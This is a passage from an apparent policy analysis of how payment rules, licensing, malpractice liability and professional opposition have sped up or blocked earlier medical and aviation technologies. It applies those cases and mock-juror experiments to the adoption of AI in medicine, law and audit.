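The British government's 2026 research is a partial exception, because it covers human input and oversight as well as adoption. But a survey of all businesses can describe oversight only in general terms. For a licensed profession, it would be more useful to know the share of prescriptions, court filings or audit opinions that went out without a person approving them. Regulators could collect some of this without a survey, since a prescription normally has to carry the name of whoever authorised it.

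## The historical record: earlier technologies in medicine and aviation

Liability-heavy fields have adopted some earlier technologies slowly, some abruptly, and some slowly for years and then suddenly. Most American hospitals kept paper records until Congress paid them to change. Radiologists rarely used cancer-detection software for four years, but within six years of a rise in Medicare fees they were using it on most mammograms. But a machine that sedated patients without an anaesthetist found almost no buyers after it was approved, and large airliners still carry two pilots more than forty years after automation began to replace the third crew member.

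We cannot tell from surveys of current use whether a sector that has been slow to adopt AI is about to change quickly. We can get some idea of what to expect from the events that allowed or blocked the spread of earlier technologies, and from the safety evidence available at the time.

### Electronic records and the 2009 subsidy

In 2008 only 9.4 per cent of American hospitals outside the federal system had even a basic electronic health record, software that stores notes, test results and prescriptions in place of a paper chart. Congress passed the HITECH Act the following year. From 2011 the government paid hospitals extra for using certified records systems, and from 2015 it cut Medicare payments to those that did not use them as required. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The share of hospitals with a basic system rose from 12.2 per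 cent in 2009 to 83.8 per cent in 2015, according to MeriTalk's *Nearly all hospitals have electronic health records, study finds*.

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and a Harvard colleague compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the money with 851 that were not, from 2008 to 2015. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 points a year afterwards. Annual growth therefore rose by 11 points in the eligible group and 3.2 points in the ineligible group, a difference of about 8 points.

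The HITECH incentives probably brought hospitals' adoption of electronic health records forward by many years. At the earlier pace of 3.2 percentage points a year, only about a third of hospitals would have had a basic system by 2015. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that adoption would not have occurred without the $21 billion in incentives. This overstates their effect, since adoption also sped up a little at hospitals that weren't eligible for the money. Those were mostly specialist hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, and may have had less use for the same software.

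The obstacles to electronic records that hospitals most often named to researchers were cost, getting doctors to cooperate, and the complexity of the federal requirements (Mathias, 2015, *EHR adoption up, but challenges continue*). No licensing rule had kept hospitals on paper. Small and rural hospitals were still behind when the penalties began. A field full of licensed professionals can thus be late to adopt software for the same reason a small shop can, because the software costs money and somebody else gets much of the benefit.

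The safety evidence in 2009 was mixed. A few hospitals had used electronic records for decades. But in 2005 doctors at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh reported more deaths among children transferred there after it introduced electronic ordering of drugs and tests. A children's hospital in Seattle found no such rise with similar software, which suggests that how a hospital installed the software mattered. Certification under the new scheme checked that a system had the required functions but did not require evidence that patients did better.

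### Telehealth in the spring of 2020

Remote consultations spread within weeks at the start of the pandemic. Before March 2020, Medicare paid for video visits mainly for patients in rural areas, and most of them had to travel to a clinic to take the call. The government waived those conditions as hospitals filled up. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, telehealth rose from 0.1 per cent of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5 per cent in April. Medicare paid for about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020.

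Video calling hardly improved in those two months. Officials changed the payment rules, relaxed enforcement of privacy law so that doctors could use ordinary video apps, and in many states let doctors treat patients across state lines. Patients also had a strong reason to stay home. All this happened at once, so the jump does not measure the effect of the waivers alone.

Doctors had tested remote care for years in fields such as psychiatry and stroke, but never as a substitute for nearly half of primary care. Weak evidence was easier to accept in April 2020, when the alternative was often no appointment or a risk of infection. Use of remote care fell after the first wave but stayed far above its pre-pandemic level, and Congress repeatedly extended most of the Medicare waivers.

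One waiver let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never met in person. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder of Done, a telehealth company, of conspiring to distribute Adderall and other stimulants illegally. The case is an example of a business exploiting a waiver that regulators had issued in a hurry, though a single prosecution is weak evidence of how common such abuse was.

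### Mammography software that Medicare paid for

Computer-aided detection marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might be cancer, and a radiologist then decides whether the patient needs more tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such program in 1998. By 2001, radiologists were using the software on less than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for computer-aided readings in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software on 74 per cent of screening mammograms among Medicare patients (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). There was no comparison group like the ineligible hospitals, so the timing is the main evidence that the payment caused the rise.

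Early evidence for the software came from laboratory studies, in which it found cancers on mammograms that researchers had selected. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* quotes Joshua Fenton, a doctor at the University of California, Davis, as saying that nobody had done a large review in community practice before the technology spread. Fenton and colleagues published one in 2007. They followed 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites introduced the software in that period.

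At those seven sites, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7 per cent, and the rate of cancer detection did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. Defenders of the software reasonably replied that Fenton had studied its first years, when radiologists were still learning to use it and most images were on film.

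Lehman and colleagues tested that reply with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens with or without the software. They caught 85.3 per cent of cancers with it and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The results were no better when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. The 107 radiologists who sometimes worked without the software caught 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

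The number of false marks helps explain the failure. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women screened, while radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. An earlier experiment had also found that radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when the software left them unmarked.

A European randomised trial reached a more favourable conclusion. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* found that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. This does not contradict Lehman's result, because American radiologists usually read alone, so there the software assisted a single reader instead of replacing a second one.

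Unfavourable findings had little visible effect on use of the software. By 2012, five years after Fenton's study, digital mammograms read with it made up 83 per cent of all screens in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. Part of the growth came from the move from film to digital images. American health care was spending over $400 million a year on the software. In 2015 Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage for it, MDedge reported.

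### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection involved in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, whose records software is in more than half of American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes. The model used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released it in 2018 without the FDA review that medical devices normally need, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals that already had Epic's records software did not need to install a separate system, so the 2009 subsidy had indirectly helped the model spread.

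Researchers often grade such models by how likely they are to give a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would achieve 50 per cent. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of Epic's model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model achieved 63 per cent, compared with the 76 to 83 per cent in Epic's own information sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

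Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model's score also depended on when its predictions were made. A second Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), covered 77,000 patients. The model scored 87 per cent when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53 per cent when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The likely reason is that the model had learned to use the tests and treatments doctors ordered when they suspected sepsis, so its warnings were most accurate when doctors no longer needed them.

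Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 82 and 92 per cent, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the old one on the same visits. It still performed well when they counted only predictions made before doctors began to act.

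False alarms are still a problem. With the alert set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. At Michigan the researchers had to leave out 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

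In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Hospitals report checking their models more than before. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 71 per cent of hospitals used some predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 71 per cent said they checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 63 per cent a year earlier, though their survey answers don't show how good the checks were.

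From January 2025, federal rules required developers of certified records software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including the data behind it and how well it worked. In October 2026 ONC abolished that requirement and another to manage the tools' risks, effective 28 December. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions and that the cost discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) responds that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, which must now ask for the same facts in their contracts. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this, but small rural hospitals have less bargaining power.

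Outside testing was feasible before wide use. The developers of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, another prediction tool, obtained FDA authorisation and published results from an external group of patients. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports that the tool scored 81 per cent in that group.

### Sedasys: approval without adoption

Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson company, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations while monitoring their vital signs. A nurse or doctor supervised, but no anaesthetist had to be in the room. The machine took over a task that the drug's label reserved for people trained in general anaesthesia, so it came closer to delegated authority than any of the technologies above.

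An FDA advisory panel backed Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys sedation system by 8 votes to 2 in May 2009, with conditions, according to The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA still rejected it in 2010 because it wanted more data from a trial with anaesthetists in the comparison group. Johnson & Johnson complained that nobody had asked for this earlier. The request was sensible in one respect, because the machine would replace anaesthetists and only a comparison with them could show whether it was as safe.

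The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection, citing a lack of safety data, limits in how the device measured patients' oxygen and breathing, and the device's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness. These are real medical concerns, but the society's members also stood to lose work. The FDA (2013) approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for minimal to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during a few types of routine procedure.

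The Sedasys machine went on sale in October 2014. Gizmodo reported that four hospitals were using it by mid-2015, and Johnson & Johnson left the business in March 2016. *Case study*, from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, attributes the exit to weak demand, and the weak demand to anaesthetists' opposition and the short list of permitted procedures. The company's restructuring of its device business also contributed, as did a recall in the FDA's most serious class, which began in May 2015 because some disinfectants damaged the plastic of the control unit. Because Sedasys was on the market for only 17 months, it is better evidence that approval does not guarantee adoption than that anaesthetists can keep such machines out permanently.

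### From three crew members to two pilots

Until the early 1980s, most large airliners carried a flight engineer who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. American rules had required one on heavy aircraft since the late 1940s. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration began to judge crew size by workload instead of weight. It certified smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, wanted a third crew member, and some airlines carried one on the 737 for years.

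A presidential task force ended the dispute in 1981, when it concluded that safety did not require a third crew member on the new generation of airliners. Smaller jets had by then flown with two pilots for more than a decade, so the task force could compare accident records instead of relying on manufacturers' promises. Boeing's 767 entered service with two pilots the following year, and Boeing and Airbus have designed all their new airliners for two pilots since. The fleet changed more slowly than the designs, because airlines kept flying older three-person jets such as the Boeing 727 into the 2000s.

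Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded from interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety.

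Several of their reasons concern what the second pilot does without being asked. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's incapacitation. Sensors detect incapacitation less accurately, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired, and software that looks for unusual control inputs helps little when no inputs are due. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error went uncorrected until the other pilot returned to the cockpit.

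The sleeping pilot can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after being woken, so waking them is not a quick remedy. The trial procedure required pilots to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes after waking, which most found hard. The solo stretches lasted 150 minutes, longer than healthy pilots go between toilet breaks, which is a little over two hours on average.

These findings apply to current cockpits. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links EASA's decision to pause its work to strong opposition from pilots' unions, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. Union pressure may have affected the timing, but the gaps in detecting pilot incapacity and checking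 errors would exist without it. The researchers also expected little financial gain unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

### What separated slow adoption from sudden adoption

| Technology | Use before and after | What released or blocked it | Safety evidence at that point | Who made the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic records | 12% of hospitals in 2009; 84% in 2015 | Subsidy, then penalties | Mixed; certification checked functions | Clinicians |
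| Telehealth | 0.1% of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020; 43.5% in April | Emergency waivers | Good in some specialties, untested at this scale | Clinicians |
| Mammography software | Under 5% of screens in 2001; 74% of Medicare screens in 2008 | Higher Medicare payment | Laboratory studies | Radiologists |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | None before 2018; hundreds of hospitals by 2021 | Came with existing records software | Mostly the developer's own | Clinicians |
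| Sedasys | None before 2014; four hospitals in mid-2015 | Professional opposition, narrow approval, weak sales | Trial data that the FDA had reviewed | Machine, under a nurse's or doctor's supervision |
| Two-pilot airliners | Three crew on most large jets before 1982; two pilots on new designs since | Task force ruling after a union dispute | Over a decade of service on smaller jets | Pilots, with automated system monitoring |
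| One pilot during cruise | No large airliners before or after | Regulator paused work in 2025 | Simulators; equal safety not shown | One pilot, with more automation |

A long delay did not by itself produce good evidence. Mammography software was little used for four years after approval, long enough for a large study in ordinary clinics, but nobody completed one before Medicare raised the fee. Airlines got good evidence from a longer delay because some were already flying with two pilots and investigators recorded every serious accident. Aircraft makers researching single-pilot flight must show that it is equally safe before they may proceed. Medicare did not require such proof for mammography software, and nobody required it of Epic before hospitals started using its sepsis model.

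Payment made adoption fast in two of the cases, and in the mammography case it kept use high after the evidence had turned against the technology. Penalties came too late to explain most of the growth in electronic records. The emergency had the fastest effect, though it acted through payment and privacy rules that officials could change in days. The sepsis model spread without any of these, since it cost little for hospitals that already used Epic and no regulator blocked it.

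Professional opposition was strong where a machine would take over a professional's work. Anaesthetists and pilots fought to stay in the operating room and the cockpit, whereas radiologists kept their role and their practices could bill for the software. Regulators also demanded more evidence for machines that would take over professionals' work, and for good reason, because fewer people would be there to catch a mistake. There are too few cases to tell how much of the resistance came from professionals protecting their jobs and how much came from caution.

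Late abrupt adoption, in which years of little use end in a sudden rise, therefore has precedents among tools that inform or record a professional's decisions. None of these cases shows it happening with delegated authority, where a machine acts alone. Automatic prescription renewal also delegates authority, so it resembles Sedasys more than mammography software, although a refill is less dangerous than sedation and displaces less of a doctor's income. But none of the cases combined a machine that acts alone with a generous payment for using it, so they give only modest reassurance that delegated authority will not spread abruptly too.

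Mistakes were also slow to reverse. Clinics went on using mammography software for years after Fenton's study, and many organisations kept the first sepsis model after Epic released a better one. Sedasys disappeared quickly, but only four hospitals were using it.

### Limits of the historical cases

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them. A device that spread steadily through hospitals, worked as expected and caused no controversy would have led to fewer studies and no headlines, so sudden rises and public failures are probably more common in this set than in medicine as a whole. Estimating how often late adoption ends abruptly would require a list of all devices approved in a given period.

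Five of the technologies come from American medicine, where one large public insurer, Medicare, can change a fee for the whole country. A health service that buys equipment centrally might hold a tool back longer and then introduce it everywhere at once. None of the technologies come from law or audit, which have no equivalent of Medicare to unblock adoption by paying for a technology. The adoption figures also count different things, such as hospitals, visits, scans and aircraft designs, so the speeds in the table are only roughly comparable.

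AI differs from these earlier technologies most in how fast it improves. Mammography software and flight instruments changed little during the years it took to study them, so the results still applied when they were published. Epic's second sepsis model had been on the market for more than three years when Wong and colleagues published the first large test of it at several independent sites. Several generations of general-purpose AI models now appear in that time. Late adopters of AI may get a much better product than early adopters did, but the published safety evidence may be about a system that is no longer sold.

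## Legal analysis and experiments: how licensing and liability slow adoption or force it

Licensing laws mostly restrict delegating authority to AI. Negligence law also applies when AI only gives advice, and it can discourage or encourage adoption. Doctors may avoid AI for fear of being held liable for its mistakes. But in experiments, mock jurors blamed doctors more when they missed something that AI had caught, and some legal scholars expect courts to eventually find doctors negligent for not using AI at all.

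### How each rule affects the decision to adopt

If a company sells an AI system that prescribes antibiotics for urinary infections, pharmacists may not fill prescriptions the system issues alone, because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The company can pay a doctor to sign each prescription, which uses up much of the saving, or seek a waiver like the one Utah granted for prescription renewals. A company whose chatbot advises a tenant on an eviction claim may be accused of practising law without a licence, although a lawyer may use the same chatbot to prepare the same advice. In audit, software can test every entry in a listed company's ledger, but in the United States only a registered accounting firm may sign the opinion on the company's accounts.

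Legislators can also explicitly bar AI from an activity. AJMC (2026) cites an August 2025 Illinois law that prohibits AI therapy. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling.

Liability affects advisory use too. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system has still made the decision, and the supplier's contract may say so. She bears much of the loss from bad advice, while the patient and the hospital get most of the benefit from good advice. Radiologists disagree about whether this will last. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI system's errors, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

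Insurers either price this uncertainty or refuse to cover it. They set premiums from past claims, and a new use of AI has none. Some may cover it only if a human checks the output. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general business liability, not medical malpractice, but a malpractice insurer could write similar exclusions. Even with a state waiver, a clinic might then keep its AI prescriber switched off, because a single uninsured claim could bankrupt the clinic. Insurance could also speed adoption if insurers found that clinics with AI had fewer claims and offered them a discount.

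Payment rules determine who keeps the money that AI saves. A clinic paid for each consultation with a doctor may have nothing to bill if software handles the visit alone. A lawyer who charges by the hour loses income when AI shortens the job, unless she fills the time with work for other clients. Auditors often agree on a fee in advance and so keep the saving, which gives them a stronger financial reason to automate than hourly lawyers.

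Professional boards decide what counts as practising the profession and whom to discipline, and practitioners often hold most of the seats. North Carolina's dental board, where dentists held six of the eight seats, ordered salons and kiosks to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold more cheaply than dentists did. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active practitioners is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. A medical board could similarly try to stop an AI from prescribing, and its members might sincerely think the AI is dangerous. By contrast, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies and allowed accountants only two of the five seats.

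### Experiments with mock jurors

Few courts have ruled on a doctor's use of AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 23, 2026) describes the best-known work. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025.

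Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Bernstein and colleagues randomly varied whether AI had assisted the radiologist, whether it had detected the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it made errors.

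In the brain-bleed case, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was 50 per cent when AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent when AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The six-point fall could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, but the 17-point rise is less likely to be. In the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. When AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

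In March 2026, the same group published a test of a possible remedy in *Nature Health*. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the warning. That fell to 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand. A second reading therefore protects the radiologist, but it takes time that the hospital may have bought the software to save.

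*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment, on treatment decisions. The team recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed the checks. Participants read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

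*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| Average rating (7 = most reasonable) | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
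|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of AI advice most clearly. In 2020, giving the standard dose against AI advice lowered the rating by 1.22 points. Standard care therefore gave doctors who ignored unusual AI advice less protection than legal scholars had predicted. By 2023 the gap among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 points. Differences in recruitment and in who passed the checks may explain part of the change, but the change is still a reason not to treat any single figure as a fixed fact about juries. Among German doctors the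 gap for the standard dose was 0.24 points, which could be due to chance.

All these experiments suggest that following AI advice seldom makes a doctor look worse and often makes her look better. They are weaker evidence about verdicts, because participants judged short written cases without deliberating or hearing rival experts, and most real claims settle before trial. The radiology experiments may understate the effect of AI advice in court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to the jury, and an AI warning saved with the scan would point it out.

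### A radiologist's legal costs with and without AI

Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on how often patients come to harm as well as on how jurors judge the doctor afterwards. AI can lower the first while raising the second. In simple form, the expected cost is

C = M × s × v × D

where M is the number of harmful misses, s the chance that a harmed patient sues, v the chance that the patient wins, and D the award.

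An imaginary radiologist reads 10,000 head scans a year and misses 20 bleeds. One in 20 of those patients sues, and the average award is $1 million. She then gets an AI system that flags 12 of those 20 bleeds, and she accepts eight of the warnings and wrongly dismisses four. This example takes her chances of losing a lawsuit from the brain-bleed experiment, treating each participant's opinion as a verdict. The other numbers are invented.

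| | Missed bleeds | Expected lawsuits | Chance of losing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 1.0 | 56% | $560,000 |
| With AI: both missed the bleed | 8 | 0.4 | 50% | $200,000 |
| With AI: she dismissed a correct warning | 4 | 0.2 | 73% | $146,000 |
| Total with AI | 12 | 0.6 | | $346,000 |

AI cuts her expected cost by more than a third, even though jurors punish her for disagreeing with it. It would raise the cost only if she accepted two or fewer of the 12 correct warnings. Her insurer would pay most of the cost, so she would notice the difference mainly in her premium.

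But the incentive changes once a warning is on the screen. Suppose the doctor is 98 per cent sure that it is false. Dismissing it still carries an expected legal cost of 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.73 × $1 million, or $730. Ordering another scan costs her nothing, although it makes the patient anxious and someone else has to pay for it. Bernstein warned Axios about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. The law can therefore encourage a doctor to use AI while discouraging her from using her own judgement about its output.

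### When not using AI becomes negligent

In the example above, the radiologist was free to work without AI. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that American malpractice law would take this freedom away once AI was demonstrably better at diagnosis, and that the result could eventually be dangerous.

American courts have long been willing to find a whole industry negligent. In 1928 storms sank barges whose tugs, including the T.J. Hooper, had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Most coastal tugs did not carry one, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that an entire trade may lag behind in adopting useful devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. He later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

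B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. In the radiology example, AI prevents eight misses in 10,000 scans. If each miss does $1 million of harm, the expected benefit is $800 a scan. Suppose the software costs $5 a scan, and false alarms add $50 in unnecessary tests. By Hand's formula, the hospital should buy it.

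Doctors were long an exception, because courts judged them by what other doctors customarily did, but that protection has weakened. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 2000 count in which a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom and nine more had begun to judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do. They also cite research suggesting that doctors respond to changes in the legal standard. When states replaced customary local standards with a national test of reasonable care, their doctors' rates of adopting innovations moved towards the national average.

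When doctors come under legal pressure to adopt AI depends on which rule their state uses. Where courts ask what is reasonable, the pressure starts when good evidence appears. Where courts defer to custom, a doctor has little legal reason to adopt AI until most of her peers have, and then she has a strong one. This is one way adoption could come late and abruptly without any change in statute or payment.

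Medical standards have sometimes changed quickly. In 1910 a court in Washington state declined to treat the failure to take an X-ray as negligence in itself, but by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that such a failure could establish a case against a doctor. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first clinical articles. AI could become standard even faster, because a hospital can send scans to a remote system instead of buying an expensive machine. Lawsuits have also followed new imaging technology more quickly over time. According to Berlin's figures, cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, and the first over magnetic resonance imaging came after only four.

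Courts can also help keep a technology in use after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined that claim, but juries kept finding against doctors, and hospitals still monitor most births this way. Courts could make the same mistake with AI if they made its use compulsory on early evidence.

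Froomkin and colleagues worry most about what happens after AI becomes the standard. A doctor who overrules a system with a better record takes a serious legal risk, and a hospital that pays for both has a reason to drop the doctor. Fewer students then train in the specialty. New medical records increasingly contain the AI's diagnoses, so later systems learn from earlier ones' conclusions. If the AI consistently misdiagnoses a rare condition, and doctors treat patients accordingly, the data may never reveal the error. Once AI also chooses the treatment, patients with the same symptoms get the same care, and the data lose the variation that might expose a mistake.

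Froomkin and colleagues propose defining the standard of care as AI plus meaningful participation by a doctor. They accept that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both, and that it might be worse for an individual patient whom the machine alone would treat better. The proposal also depends on doctors' ability to notice AI errors, and it would do nothing about ordinary cost-cutting, which Froomkin and colleagues think could push doctors out even without pressure from the courts.

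Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average results do not by themselves create a legal duty to use AI, at least under English law. A doctor in England is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that a duty arises only when medical institutions have endorsed the system and doctors have enough information to judge its advice. Average performance can hide serious failures. For example, a system that detects skin cancer better than a dermatologist overall might still do worse on dark skin.

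The two positions may differ more about timing than outcome. English judges already give weight to national clinical guidelines, and a doctor who departs from one has to explain why. If a guideline recommended an AI system, ignoring that advice would become risky in England too. That would leave the decision to adopt with institutions that can examine the evidence, which seems safer than leaving it to whichever lawsuit comes first. But a cautious institution could then delay a useful tool for every hospital in the country.

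Law and audit could see the same reversal. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee wrote that lawyers might eventually need generative AI to do some tasks competently. A lawyer who misses a decisive document that ordinary search software would have found already has to justify the omission. In audit, a scandal has produced such a change before. In the late 1930s investigators discovered that about $19 million of assets at the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist, although its auditors had followed normal practice. The American accounting profession soon required auditors to physically check inventory and to confirm with customers what they owed.

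AI could create a new version of that problem for auditors. Software that examines every transaction will flag many harmless ones, and the audit file will show which warnings the team dismissed. If a dismissed warning turns out to have been correct, the auditor may be in the same position as the radiologist who overruled one. No comparable experiment has tested how jurors would judge an auditor. A duty to use AI in audits also seems unlikely soon, because claimants would need evidence that it improves them. In 2025 Britain's audit regulator found that the largest firms were not formally measuring whether their automated tools improved audit quality.

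### The American Medical Association's proposals

In late October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief on who should pay when clinical AI harms a patient. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from faults that doctors cannot control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses.

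The AMA turned this into a lobbying position in November. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the association wants federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposal, developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or supplier that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

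The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a doctor cannot see. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor might have no way to check what data it had used. Suppliers can also escape liability by contract. In an Alabama case about a patient's death after heart screening, the software developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers are best able to fix hidden faults, and making them pay for those faults would give them an incentive to do so.

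A broad shield has drawbacks, however. A doctor who is safe from lawsuits as long as she uses the product as intended has less reason to question its output, and her checking is the main justification for keeping her in the process. Patients could also find it harder to get compensation. It is already difficult to prove that a doctor ignored an obvious symptom, and proving a defect in an opaque model may require access to the developer's data and expensive experts. A narrower law could avoid some of these problems by protecting doctors only from liability for errors they could not reasonably have detected.

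Compulsory insurance would help patients with claims against small companies that have few assets. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, so high premiums could keep small developers out and favour large ones. Industry has objected most clearly to a related proposal, extra monitoring of products already on sale. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to avoid it where the burden is out of proportion to the risk. Hospitals generally want developers to do that monitoring.

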